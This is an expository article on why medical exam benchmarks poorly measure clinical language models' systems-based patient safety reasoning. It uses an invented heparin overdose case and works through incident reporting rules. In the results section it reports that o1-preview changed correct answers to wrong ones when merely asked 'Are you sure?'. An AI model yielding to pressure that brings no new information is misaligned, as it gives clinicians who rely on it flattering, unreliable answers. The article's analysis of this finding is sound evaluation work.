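# Evaluating systems-based patient safety reasoning in clinical language models

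## What systems-based practice and patient safety mean

Patient safety is the field that deals with harm caused by medical care rather than by the patient's disease. Some of this harm happens because a clinician did not know something, but much of it happens because a message got lost between shifts, two drugs came in nearly identical packaging, a ward was short of staff, or nobody could follow the written procedure in practice. Physicians in training in the United States must learn to recognise and correct such failures as part of systems-based practice, the competency of understanding the wider care system and working well within it.

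Hospitals now use language models for some of their work. These programs learn patterns from large amounts of text and produce new text on request. A clinical language model is one that staff use to care for patients or run a hospital, whether or not its developer built it for medicine. Staff use these models to draft notes and discharge summaries, condense long records, answer questions about treatment and prepare replies to patients' messages. Researchers and some hospitals also try them on incident reports, which staff file after an event that harmed or could have harmed a patient. A model that answers exam questions well may or may not reason well about safety problems such as a lost message or a confusing vial.

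For a long time, medicine attributed errors to the individuals who made them. PSNet's *Systems Approach* (2019), a primer on the patient safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, credits the modern systems approach to the British psychologist James Reason. He studied accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power and found that one person's isolated error almost never causes a catastrophe. In the 1990s, physicians also had to accept that medical injuries were mostly preventable and far more common than they had thought. The National Academies' *To Err Is Human* (2000) brought the subject to national attention in the United States. By then, the body that accredits physician training had added systems to its requirements.

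### One competency out of six

That body is the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which oversees residency, the years of supervised hospital work after medical school. Its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) list six competencies: professionalism, patient care and procedural skills, medical knowledge, practice-based learning and improvement, interpersonal and communication skills, and systems-based practice. ACGME therefore already treats knowing medicine and working well in a care system as separate things to assess. Practice-based learning concerns how residents improve their own work, while systems-based practice requires them to show "awareness of and responsiveness to the larger context and system of health care".

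Eight sub-requirements specify what this involves. Residents must work effectively in different care settings, coordinate care across them, advocate for better systems, weigh costs and risks, understand health care finance and speak up for patients' goals. Only two sub-requirements deal directly with error. One requires residents to take part in "identifying system errors and implementing potential systems solutions", and the other requires them to use safety tools and disclose safety events, real or simulated. While it revises the requirements, ACGME has suspended enforcement of a related rule that programmes must provide formal teaching on patient safety.

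Systems-based practice is a broad competency, and DeWaters, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Based Practice Core Competency*, attribute part of the difficulty of teaching and assessing it to an unclear definition. They invited 6,899 residents and teaching physicians at ten US institutions to rate themselves, and 1,436 (21%) replied. About 40% reported adequate skill in contributing to system-level improvements, where "adequate" seems to mean "very good" or "excellent" on a five-point scale. About 30% said that senior physicians gave formal feedback on the subject. The answers date from 2021, the response rate was low, and the institutions had already shown an interest in the topic, so the true figures may well be worse. This makes the survey a weak baseline for comparing a language model with "physician-level" systems-based practice.

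The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three parts: Step 1, Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (CK) and Step 3. The exam's content outline (USMLE, 2024) includes systems-based practice and patient safety as one part of "Social Sciences", alongside communication, medical ethics and law, and health policy and economics. The entry is long and quite specific, including staffing, scheduling, handoffs between shifts, event reporting and forcing functions, which are design features that block a wrong action, such as a connector that fits only the right tube.

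USMLE's *Step 1 Exam Content* does not list systems-based practice; the only social science topic it lists is communication, at 6–9%. USMLE's *Step 2 CK Exam Content* assigns 5–7% of questions to systems-based practice and patient safety. The exam now has sixteen blocks of at most 20 questions, so at most 22 questions cover these topics, and a candidate who missed them all would lose about seven percentage points. Step 3 covers the topic on its first day, which, according to USMLE's *Step 3 Exam Content*, consists entirely of multiple-choice questions.

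### Events, errors and what lies behind them

An adverse event is an injury caused by medical care rather than by the patient's underlying disease. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019) gives two examples from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, a study of medical injury. In the first, a patient had a stroke during a necessary, properly performed angiogram (an X-ray study of the blood vessels), which was an adverse event but not a preventable one. In the second, a physician reassured a man with rectal bleeding after a limited examination. Twenty-two months later the man was found to have colon cancer that had spread, which reviewers thought a proper work-up might have caught in time. Although these cases are clear, PSNet warns that on ordinary charts even highly trained reviewers usually reach only moderate agreement on whether an adverse event occurred, and they may then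 disagree about whether it was preventable.

A near miss is an event that could have injured a patient but did not, through luck or early detection. Official glossaries differ on which events qualify. PSNet's example of a near miss is almost exactly the case of a nurse who hands a patient the wrong pills, which the patient notices and refuses. *Patient Safety Definitions*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), reserves "near miss" for events that never reached a patient and gives nearly the same case as an example of a patient safety incident. Whether a model is correct to label the refused pills a near miss therefore depends on which glossary the scorer uses.

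Other terms concern causes. An active error is made by a frontline worker, and according to the National Academies glossary, its effects appear almost immediately. A latent condition is a weakness in equipment, staffing, layout or procedure that exists before anyone makes an error. (These are also called "active failures" and "latent errors".) Reason (2000), in *Human error*, traces latent conditions to decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and notes that those decisions need not have been bad. Some latent conditions, such as understaffing and fatigue, provoke errors. Others weaken the defences that should catch errors, as when staff have stopped trusting an alarm or a procedure does not work. Latent conditions can lie dormant for years, but staff can find and repair them before anyone is harmed, whereas the exact form of the next active error is hard to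 foresee.

A contributing factor, the broadest of these terms, is any circumstance that made an event more likely or its harm worse. This includes latent conditions and temporary circumstances, such as a distraction on the morning of the event.

Reason uses the Swiss cheese model to explain how all this combines. Each defence, whether an alarm, a trained person or a checking procedure, is a slice with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. Patients usually come to harm only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

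In one such case on PSNet, a 65-year-old woman came in for a trigger finger release, but the surgeon performed a carpal tunnel release, a different hand operation. The active error was plainly the surgeon's, but the operation was the surgeon's last of six scheduled that day. A consultation elsewhere in the hospital and a very distressed previous patient had distracted the surgeon, and delays had changed who was on the team. The patient spoke only Spanish, no interpreter was available, and only the surgeon could talk to her. The team held no formal time-out, the pause in which everyone confirms the patient and the procedure. The nurses had to turn away from the operation to read the computer monitors.

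PSNet classifies the surgeon's error as a slip, which is a lapse in something people do automatically. A mistake, by contrast, is a wrong choice, and more often comes from inexperience or poor training. More training or supervision can reduce mistakes, but it does little about slips, which are much more common, and the next surgeon would still work in the same room with the same monitors. Hospitals have nevertheless tended to respond to every error with retraining.

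This view still allows for individual blame. Reason grants that some unsafe acts are egregious, and argues that staff will report errors only if they share an understanding of where blameless conduct ends. He supports his claim that the vast majority of unsafe acts are not egregious with evidence from aviation maintenance, where reviewers judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless. That figure comes from another industry and depends on the reviewers' judgement of blame. A stronger argument is that mishaps recur because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people, so replacing the person leaves those circumstances unchanged.

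### Describing a work system

Investigators still need a way to avoid stopping at the first latent condition they find. One standard aid is the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model. *Human Factors and Organizational Issues in Health Informatics*, a 2025 review, describes it as widely used across care settings. The model divides a work system into people, tasks, tools and technology, organisation, and environment. The work system shapes processes, meaning the work as people actually do it, and these processes shape outcomes for patients and staff. People then adapt the system in response to those outcomes.

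NHS England's *SEIPS quick reference guide and work system explorer* (2022) applies the model to patient safety incidents in the English health service. It lists six elements because it splits the environment into internal factors, such as layout, noise and lighting, and external factors, such as regulation and funding. People are at the centre of its diagram because design should support them, not compensate for them. The guide tells investigators to look for interactions between elements rather than linear cause and effect. A list of factors under five headings, which language models readily produce, is therefore at best half of a SEIPS analysis, because it leaves out those interactions.

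### A heparin overdose

In an invented case, a patient with a blood clot in the lung is due 5,000 units of heparin, a drug that slows clotting, by injection into a vein. The hospital's ordering software displays the dose by default as a volume, 5 mL, which is correct for vials that contain 1,000 units per millilitre. This week the ward's drug drawer also holds vials of 10,000 units per millilitre, with the same colour of cap and almost the same label. The day nurse, who has two new admissions waiting, hands over in about a minute and does not mention the stronger vials. The night nurse, working alone, reads "5 mL", picks up one of the stronger vials, draws up 5 mL and gives 50,000 units, ten times the intended dose. Twenty minutes later a colleague notices the empty vial. The patient looks well, and the laboratory has not yet returned a blood test result.

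A physician treating a heparin overdose most urgently needs to know that protamine sulfate reverses heparin. This makes a good exam question because it has one correct answer, which is the same in every hospital. But a physician can know the answer without knowing why the overdose happened or whether the patient in the next bed is about to get one too.

Those are systems questions, and two of them are what made the error likely and what is still unknown. Sorted by the parts of SEIPS, the answers might begin like this:

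| Part of the work system | What made the error likely | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| People | A nurse new to the shift who relied on a one-minute handover | Whether the day nurse knew about the stronger vials |
| Tasks | Measuring a high-risk drug by volume, with no second check | Whether ward policy requires a second check, and whether staff can manage one at night |
| Tools and technology | A default display in millilitres; look-alike vials | Whether the same default applies to every heparin order in the hospital |
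| Organisation | Too little time for handover; new stock without a warning to staff | Who decided to stock the stronger vials, and why |
| Environment | Both strengths in one drawer | Whether other wards store them the same way |

The night nurse's active error was picking up the wrong vial, which was very probably a slip. The default display and the shared drawer were latent conditions, and neither would have been enough alone. If the drawer had held only the weaker vials, "5 mL" would have given the right dose, as it presumably had for months. If the order had been displayed in units, the nurse would have had to check the strength on the label to work out the volume. An answer that lists "look-alike vials" and "software default" as separate items doesn't explain how they combined.

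The correct term for the event depends on whether the patient bleeds, which is unknown. If the patient bleeds, it was a preventable adverse event. If not, it was a near miss under PSNet's definition, but IHI's definition excludes it because the drug reached the patient. Whether the hospital must report the event to an outside body also depends on the outcome, as well as on local law.

To try to prevent a repeat, the hospital could send the nurse on a course. It could also take the stronger vials off the ward and make the software display units. Safety specialists would place these two changes higher on an action hierarchy, which ranks remedies by how little they depend on people remembering to be careful. After a serious event, hospitals usually settle such matters through root cause analysis, which PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019) describes as a structured method that looks for underlying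 problems and avoids focusing on individuals' mistakes.

Staff can also do this kind of thinking before anyone is hurt. In failure modes effect analysis, a team lists every step of a process, here from the order to the injection, and the ways each step can go wrong. The team then estimates how likely each failure is, how likely someone is to detect it and how bad the result would be, and combines these estimates into an index that ranks the steps. A team that had done this when the new vials arrived might well have ranked the drawer near the top. However, PSNet cautions that different teams analyzing the same process may list different steps, assign different risks and reach different priorities.

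These questions require systems-based patient safety reasoning, which means working out how the organisation of care allowed or could allow harm, what is still unknown, and what change would prevent it. This is narrower than systems-based practice, much of which a resident does with colleagues over months, such as arranging a patient's move between hospitals or getting a bad procedure changed. A written test cannot assess such work in either a physician or a model. It can assess reasoning about the heparin case, but scoring the response is much harder than for the protamine question, because two experts might defend different lists of contributing factors and a good response might consist largely of requests for the facts in the right-hand column of the table.

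## What medical exam scores show and what they hide

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of exam-style medical questions, each with one correct answer. A question might ask how to reverse a heparin overdose, for example. Researchers give a model each question with its answer options and report the percentage it gets right. MedQA, a widely used benchmark, contains 61,097 questions from licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan.

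Scores on such questions have risen quickly. In *Pure Wisdom or Potemkin Villages?*, Knoedler, Alfertshofer and colleagues (2024) collected 1,840 practice questions for Step 3 of the USMLE in June 2023 and tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the model that first powered ChatGPT. It answered 56.9% correctly, close to the pass mark. Its successor, GPT-4, answered 84.7% of a smaller set of 229 correctly. In *ChatGPT-4 Omni Performance in USMLE Disciplines and Clinical Skills*, Bicknell, Butler and colleagues (2024) tested the next version, GPT-4o, on 750 practice questions for Steps 1 and 2 in May 2024. It scored 90.4%, while medical students averaged 59.3%. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam.

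A benchmark is saturated once the leading models all score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. The Japanese exam is saturated, since only about 13 questions separated the best of the four models from the worst, and no two models differed significantly. Some of the few questions that models still miss on a saturated test may be ambiguous or have a faulty answer key, so a further gain of half a point means very little. Models still have room to improve on other medical exams. In *Performance and reliability of large language models*, ten recent models averaged between 72% and 85% on the 300 questions of the European hand surgery exam.

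Abulela, Jurich and colleagues found in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* that hospital patients with certain high-risk illnesses died less often when their physicians had higher USMLE scores. We can't assume the same association holds for models. A physician with a high score has also spent years on wards under supervisors who assess the other competencies separately, and people who study hard for exams may well be careful at work too. The exam can leave most of systems-based practice to residency, but models don't go through residency, so their scores have no such assessment behind them.

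The questions may also have been in the model's training data. Knoedler and colleagues checked a sample of their questions to make sure Google had not indexed the answers, but they admit that students might have typed the same questions into ChatGPT. If such text is in a model's training data, part of its score reflects memorization.

Exam scores are still useful. A model that did not know the antidote to heparin would be unfit for most clinical work, and a high score is decent evidence that a model knows a lot of medicine and can apply it to a patient described in a paragraph. But a hospital makes a mistake if it also treats the score as evidence that the model can reason about handovers, drug storage and staffing.

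### Four ways a benchmark can hide a weakness

A model could reason badly about systems and still do very well on a knowledge benchmark, because few of the questions concern systems, each question supplies every fact the model needs, one of the options is always correct, and every wrong answer lowers the score by the same amount.

The effect of having few systems questions is simple arithmetic. Let *w* be the share of questions that concern systems, *s* the model's accuracy on those questions and *k* its accuracy on all the others. Then

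overall = *w*·*s* + (1 − *w*)·*k*

Suppose that 5% of an exam's questions concern systems, and that a model answers 60% of these and 96% of the rest correctly. Its overall score is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.030 + 0.912, or 94.2%. If it had done as well on the systems questions as on the rest, it would have scored 96%, which is 1.8 percentage points higher. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can shift a score at this level by about 1.4 points in either direction, so nobody could reliably spot the weakness on systems questions from the overall score.

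The 5% is the low end of USMLE's range for Step 2 CK, but the share in practice sets can be much smaller. Of the 375 Step 1 questions that Bicknell and colleagues used, 22 (5.9%) were classed as social sciences, a broad category that includes systems-based practice. In *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills*, Alohali, Almusaeeb and colleagues (2025) drew 40 social science questions at random from a commercial question bank, and only eight concerned systems-based practice or patient safety. If the same proportion held in Bicknell's set, about four of the 375 questions would have concerned systems, and a model that missed them all would have lost just over one percentage point. This estimate is rough because Alohali and colleagues excluded questions that needed much medical knowledge.

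The same formula gives the lowest systems score consistent with a given total. In the worst case, every error falls on a systems question, and *s* equals 1 − (1 − overall)/*w*. With *w* at 5% and a total of 94.2%, the result is below zero, so the model could have missed every systems question. At a total of 97.4%, it must have answered at least 48% of them correctly. Near-perfect scores therefore leave less room for a hidden weakness, provided systems questions do make up 5% of the test. If the share is nearer 1%, a model scoring 97.4% could still have missed them all.

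Researchers can avoid this dilution by building a test only from safety material, as with PSEBench, which concerns whether a hospital must report an incident. Such a test still has the other three problems if its questions keep the exam format.

An exam question based on the heparin case might describe a nurse who gave ten times the intended dose, a drawer that held two strengths with matching caps, and software that displayed the dose in millilitres. Examinees would then choose which of five changes would best prevent another overdose. The keyed answer would be to remove the stronger vials, and most people who have read about patient safety would pick it. But the question writer has already done the hard part, which is finding out about the drawer and the display and leaving out the many facts about the ward that did not matter. An investigator has to do this starting from an empty vial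 and a nurse who thought the dose was right.

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written case descriptions to 62.7% when the facts emerged over a conversation with the patient. Accuracy would probably also fall if a model had to interview ward staff after an incident, but the size of the drop may differ because that is a different task from taking a patient's history.

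Exams also lead test-takers to expect that every question can be answered. In the heparin case, the sensible reply to several questions is that nobody knows yet, because the blood test has not come back and no one has asked the day nurse what she knew. Gong and colleagues found that only 3 of 18 knowledge benchmarks included questions for which "insufficient information" was a valid response. On the other 15, a model scores zero on a question if it asks for a missing fact or declines to decide, but averages 25% if it guesses among four options. Developers who want higher scores therefore have a reason to train their models to guess.

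The way researchers run these tests can strengthen the effect. Desai, Gorsky and Zelenski (2026), in *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios*, asked each question in three separate sessions and took the majority answer. When GPT-4o occasionally chose two options, they refreshed the browser and repeated the question until it chose one. This is a reasonable way to score a multiple-choice test, but the scores don't show when the model chose two options or gave different answers across sessions. One question about a patient with no advance directive took seven attempts because GPT-4o moved between three options before one won a majority, and that answer counted the same as any other.

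Finally, accuracy scores weight all errors equally. A model loses one mark whether it misjudges a point of health insurance or approves 50,000 units of heparin, so two models that each miss 30 questions out of 1,000 could differ enormously in the harm their errors would do. Tests such as NOHARM, which rates the harm that advice could do in real patient cases, measure severity directly. Exam scores also don't show how often an error would be repeated in use. A hospital that builds a model into its ordering software may get the same bad advice every time the same situation comes up, which would make the model itself a latent condition.

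### Results on systems and safety questions

Alohali and colleagues reported how models do on systems questions specifically, which a total score might hide. They took 40 questions from the social sciences section of UWorld, a question bank that students use to prepare for the USMLE, and entered each one into ChatGPT or Google's Gemini with default settings. After every answer they asked "Are you sure?" and counted only the model's final choice. UWorld supplied the average score of its past users, who were mostly first- and second-year medical students.

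| | All 40 questions | Systems-based practice and quality improvement (4) | Patient safety (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 39 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 4 | 3 |
| o1-preview | 31 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| UWorld users (average) | 64% | 72.75% | 58.75% |

OpenAI's o1, designed to work through a problem step by step before answering, made its only error on a communication question. Its early version, o1-preview, did worst on systems-based practice, the only category in which users outscored any of the models.

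o1-preview's poor result on the four systems questions may be due as much to its changing answers when challenged as to weak systems reasoning. Across the whole test, it first answered 36 questions correctly. When asked "Are you sure?", it changed 12 answers and ended with 31 correct. These totals imply that it changed eight right answers to wrong ones, corrected three wrong ones and replaced one wrong answer with another. Two of the 12 changes were on systems questions. No other model changed any answers.

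The follow-up question gave the models no new information, so they had no good reason to change their answers. Similarly, in hospitals, a senior colleague's doubt can lead a junior one to abandon a correct decision. The full release of o1, from December 2024, kept all 40 of its answers, including the wrong one. This shows that the model was steady, but not whether it would change an answer when a nurse supplied a fact that contradicted it, which is arguably more important for safety.

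Four questions per category are far too few to estimate a model's ability. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true accuracies that fit an observed score reasonably well. For an observed proportion *p* on *n* questions, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

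For 3 out of 4, *p* is 0.75 and the centre of the interval is (0.75 + 0.48)/1.96, or about 63%. The margin is about 33 points, so the interval runs from 30% to 95%. GPT-4's score of 3 out of 4 on patient safety could therefore come from a model that usually gets such questions wrong or from one that almost always gets them right. Even 4 out of 4 gives an interval of 51% to 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would answer all four correctly about one time in eight.

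Across the two categories combined, o1 answered all eight questions correctly, which a model with 60% accuracy would do less than 2% of the time. This is modest evidence that o1 did not have a weakness as large as the one in the worked example, at least on questions in this format. o1-preview answered 5 of the 8 correctly, which gives an interval of 31% to 86%, too wide to support a conclusion either way. To estimate an accuracy of around 90% to within five points, a researcher would need roughly 140 questions on systems and safety alone.

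Larger sets exist, but most mix systems questions with other social sciences. Knoedler and colleagues had 141 social science questions, on which GPT-3.5 did slightly better than on the exam as a whole (61.0% against 56.9%). Their category results for GPT-4 omit social sciences. Social sciences was GPT-4o's best preclinical subject in the set Bicknell and colleagues used. Desai and colleagues drew 40 questions from UWorld's Step 2 CK bank, under a heading that includes systems-based practice and patient safety, but they don't report separate results for either topic.

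Boston University's *Artificial Intelligence May Enhance Patient Safety, say BU Researchers* reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 88% of the 50-question self-assessment for the Certified Professional in Patient Safety exam, which safety specialists take. AJMC's *Research Suggests AI Could Enhance Patient Safety but Raises Questions* lists systems thinking, measuring performance and finding solutions to risks among the areas tested. Every question is about patient safety, so the averaging problem disappears. The other three problems remain because the multiple-choice format, like that of the USMLE, supplies the facts and includes the right answer among the options.

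| Study | Questions | Model | Correct | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knoedler and colleagues | 141, social sciences, Step 3 | GPT-3.5 | 86 | 53–69% |
| Boston University | 50, patient safety certification | GPT-4 | 44 | 76–94% |
| Bicknell and colleagues | 22, social sciences, Step 1 | GPT-4o | 21 | 78–99% |
| Alohali and colleagues | 40, social sciences, Step 1 | GPT-4o | 35 | 74–95% |
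| Desai and colleagues | 40, social sciences, Step 2 CK | GPT-4o | 27 | 52–80% |
| Desai and colleagues | 40, social sciences, Step 2 CK | Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 68–91% |

GPT-4o appears three times in this table, with scores of 95%, 88% and 68%. Human users averaged 67%, 64% and 68% on the same three sets, which suggests the sets were about equally hard. Chance explains part of the spread. Some of the rest may come from the choice of questions, because Alohali and colleagues removed those that needed much medical knowledge, while Desai and colleagues kept whatever the question bank produced. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the studies. Someone at a hospital who read only one of these papers could have concluded that GPT-4o was outstanding at social sciences or that it was no better than a student, depending on the paper.

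Desai and colleagues also went beyond the licensing exam and tested models on question sets for orthopaedic surgery residents. The 49 legal questions include some on handling surgical errors and following preoperative protocols, topics fairly close to patient safety. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 48 of them correctly (98%) and GPT-4o answered 37 (76%), while residents averaged 73%. On 21 ethics questions, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 17 correctly and GPT-4o answered 14.

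Both models sometimes changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question word for word. Each did so five times on the 40 general social science questions. The explanations could also contradict each other. In one session, Claude's explanation was that a physician should keep giving blood to an unconscious patient until he was stable, even though his next of kin had objected on religious grounds. In another, it was that doing so would violate the patient's autonomy. Either explanation would have sounded convincing to someone who saw only that one.

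Across all the question sets, 17 of Claude's 20 wrong answers were also the most popular wrong answer among human users. If models tend to make the same mistakes as people, a physician who checks a model's work will miss some of its errors for the same reason the model made them. The overlap could be smaller on real cases, because 20 errors is a small sample and exam writers deliberately make some wrong options attractive.

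These studies neither show nor rule out a deficit in systems reasoning in current models. On social science questions, the better models matched or beat the human averages, and o1 made no errors on the eight most relevant questions. But the counts are very small, all the questions are multiple choice, and the newest model in the table, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from 2025. Exam questions are also a poor way to detect such a deficit if one exists.

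### From exam questions to clinical tasks

For years, research on medical language models consisted largely of giving them exams. In *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (2024), Bedi and colleagues surveyed 519 studies and found that 5% used data from real patient care. Gong and colleagues cite the same percentage from another review of 761 studies. These figures describe the early literature, and researchers have since built many tests that imitate clinical work more closely. Gong's review covers 39 benchmarks from 2017 to 2025, of which 23 appeared in the last two years.

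Gong and colleagues classified 21 of the benchmarks as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and 3 as hybrids. They report that leading models score 84–90% on knowledge, 45–69% on practice and 40–50% on safety. They therefore conclude that exam scores are "misleading proxies for clinical competence" and that hospitals should not let models act without human oversight. The advice on oversight may be sound, but these scores are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

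The review reports a gap of 39 to 45 percentage points between knowledge and practice scores, but those figures come from subtracting the lowest practice score, 45%, from the two ends of the knowledge range. Subtracting the highest practice score from the lowest knowledge score leaves a gap of 15 points. The gap is smaller still in the review's detailed results, where the best accuracy is 78.6% on MedQA, 72.4% on an Indian entrance exam and 69.2% on a Spanish licensing exam. All three are well below 84%, the low end of the knowledge range. The highest practice score in the headline range, 69.67%, is slightly above the Spanish result.

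The scores also come from different models. The MedQA score is from GPT-4, while the practice scores are from o3, o3-mini and Claude 3.5, which are all newer. Newer models usually do better, so this mismatch probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. But elsewhere in the review, o1-preview scores 96% on MedQA, so the choice of model alone can change the knowledge score by 17 points.

The percentages do not measure the same thing either:

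| Benchmark | What the model does | What the percentage counts | Best score in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Picks one of four options | Questions answered correctly | 78.6% |
| MedAgentBench | Carries out 300 tasks in a simulated patient record system | Tasks completed | 69.67% |
| HealthBench | Replies in 5,000 health conversations | Marks earned against physicians' criteria | 60% |
| DiagnosisArena | Names the diagnosis in 1,113 difficult published cases | Cases in which its first diagnosis is right | 45.82% |

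A model that scores 60% on HealthBench has earned 60% of the available marks, which does not mean that it handled 40% of the conversations badly.

The most serious problem with this comparison is that the tests differ in difficulty. DiagnosisArena produced the lowest score in the practice range, and its cases come from journals that publish them because they are hard. Gong and colleagues note that practising physicians average about 20% on the same cases, while o3-mini scored 46%. The model therefore did very well compared with people on the test that contributes most to the supposed gap. Any test-taker would show a drop like the one from 90% on easy questions to 46% on hard ones. If that drop showed a gap between knowledge and practice, physicians would have an even larger one, which would be an odd conclusion.

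The sorting of the benchmarks is also debatable, because the practice group includes 3,180 questions from the Swedish licensing exam and a set of USMLE-style questions called Medbullets, both of which look a lot like knowledge tests. The reviewers could not judge the quality of ten of the 39 benchmarks, including DiagnosisArena, on most criteria because their methods were so poorly described. Gong and colleagues have "low certainty" in comparisons of performance across benchmarks, although they call the evidence definitive in their conclusion.

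A fairer comparison gives the same models both kinds of test. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 items from MedQA, a set of licensing exam questions, and HealthBench to three general models and two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Nature Medicine* later published the study with newer models. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini scored 97.4% on the licensing questions and 79.3% on HealthBench. OpenEvidence scored 89.6% and 62.6%, and UpToDate scored 88.4% and 61.3%.

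All three systems scored 18 to 27 points lower on conversations than on exam questions. Because the two tests use different metrics, these drops do not show how much worse the systems are at practice. The order of the models is more informative because it does not depend on how the two scales relate. Gemini led on exam questions, but GPT led on HealthBench with 88.0%, almost nine points ahead of Gemini. A hospital that chose its model by exam score would therefore have picked the one that came second in conversation. However, OpenAI built HealthBench and may have trained its models towards the qualities that the benchmark rewards.

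GPT's 88.0% also shows how fast practice scores can go out of date. The best HealthBench score in Gong's review was 60%, from OpenAI's o3. The 28-point rise is approximate because the two studies did not use exactly the same items, but the 45–69% range no longer describes the strongest models.

Benchmarks built from clinical decisions in hospital records may be harder to saturate. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) built one called MR-Bench and found a "pronounced gap" between exam-level performance and accuracy on real clinical decisions, even among advanced models. They think exam questions often lack context that a clinician would need. They are also wary of open-ended tests such as HealthBench, because the results can depend on who or what grades the answers.

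The evidence supports a modest version of the claim in Gong's review. Models usually score lower when they must gather facts, use records or write a free answer than when they pick from given options, and a model's exam rank does not reliably predict its rank on those tasks. No single number describes the size of the difference across models, metrics and levels of difficulty.

The safety figure is the weakest of the three. The 40–50% range rests on one benchmark, the Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark (CSEDB), for which 32 specialist physicians wrote 2,069 open-ended questions across 26 hospital departments. In the review's detailed results, six models average 54.7% on CSEDB, which is above that range. One of the six, a medical model called MedGPT, scored 91.2%. A hospital buying a single model can learn little from an average across models that differ this much.

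"Safety" also has a narrower meaning in CSEDB than in an incident investigation. Its 17 safety criteria cover matters such as recognising when a patient should not have a drug, preventing harm and explaining risks. A model that fails on these is dangerous, but they concern only the advice a model gives about one patient's treatment. In the heparin case, a model could earn full marks for warning that 50,000 units is an overdose without addressing why both strengths were in the same drawer.

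## Deciding whether an incident must be reported

After the heparin overdose, someone on the ward should file an incident report, and a safety specialist then decides what to do with it, a process hospitals call incident triage. Part of triage is deciding whether the overdose is a reportable event, meaning one that law or policy requires the hospital to report to an outside body. The first report often omits the fact needed to decide this, and occasionally the law itself doesn't settle it. Triage therefore tests two skills that exam questions mostly don't: information seeking, which means asking for a missing fact before deciding, and abstention, which means declining to decide and passing the case to a person.

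Hospitals would like help because they have so many incident reports to read. Fong, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *Does one size fit all?*, note that almost anyone who works in a US hospital can file a report, and that many facilities have tens of thousands for analysts to review by hand. Their sample contained 47,243 reports from a single health system over about a year. By contrast, all the hospitals and surgical centres in Minnesota reported 589 events to the state in 12 months, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *Adverse Health Events Chartbook* (2026). The two counts come from different places, but clearly most incident reports never become reportable events.

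### Sorting reports by topic and severity

Most earlier research gave models an easier job, which was to sort reports into categories. Becker, Hwang and colleagues, in *Automatically Identifying Event Reports of Workplace Violence and Communication Failures*, had GPT-4o label reports from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Three clinicians first labelled 314 reports and agreed on a reference standard. The researchers scored the model with F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of the model's labels that are right, and recall *R*, the share of true cases that it finds:

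F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

GPT-4o's best F1 scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.94 across the categories. The scores of 0.94 came from reports on which all three clinicians had agreed from the start. The researchers merged the different kinds of communication failure into one category because the clinicians so rarely agreed on them.

*Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (2025) describes a tool that flags high-severity incidents in radiation oncology. Its developers used 7,094 reports from their own institution and 571 from an international database, all scored for severity by experts. Other researchers have trained models to identify contributing factors. Fong and colleagues compared how well four small models predicted the wording of reports. MedAlpaca, a medical model, did best in five of seven event categories. Falcon, a general model, tended to do better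 on everyday language, such as accounts of misunderstandings.

A model can do all of this from the text it is given, without having to detect that the text is incomplete or apply any law.

### Minnesota's rule on medication errors

Hospitals in Minnesota must report 29 kinds of event within 15 working days of discovering them, then file a root cause analysis and a plan of corrective action. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Minnesota's 29 Reportable Adverse Health Events* lists them in the words of the statute, from surgery on the wrong body part to MRI accidents and assaults. Between October 2024 and December 2025, hospitals reported medication errors that led to 25 serious injuries and 6 deaths. Electronic health records or other technology contributed to a quarter of these errors, as the default display did in the heparin case.

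The relevant clause covers "patient death or serious injury associated with a medication error", including a wrong dose, but excludes reasonable differences in clinical judgement. Giving 50,000 units instead of 5,000 is not a reasonable difference in judgement, so whether the incident must be reported depends on whether the patient suffered a serious injury and whether the overdose contributed to it.

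The state's hospital association explains both terms in MHA's *Recommendations and Guidance for Application of the Adverse Health Event Definitions* (2026). An injury is serious if, for example, it needs a major intervention, keeps the patient at a higher level of care for more than 48 hours, or takes away a bodily function for more than seven days. "Associated with" means a high clinical likelihood that the event contributed to the harm. The heparin overdose could therefore end in several ways:

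| What happened to the patient | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Received protamine and extra blood tests on the same ward, and never bled | No | Extra monitoring alone is not a serious injury |
| Bled and spent three days in intensive care | Yes | More than 48 hours at a higher level of care |
| Bled and needed surgery | Yes | Major intervention |
| Died, and the autopsy showed that the original clot was the cause | No | Evidence of a different cause |
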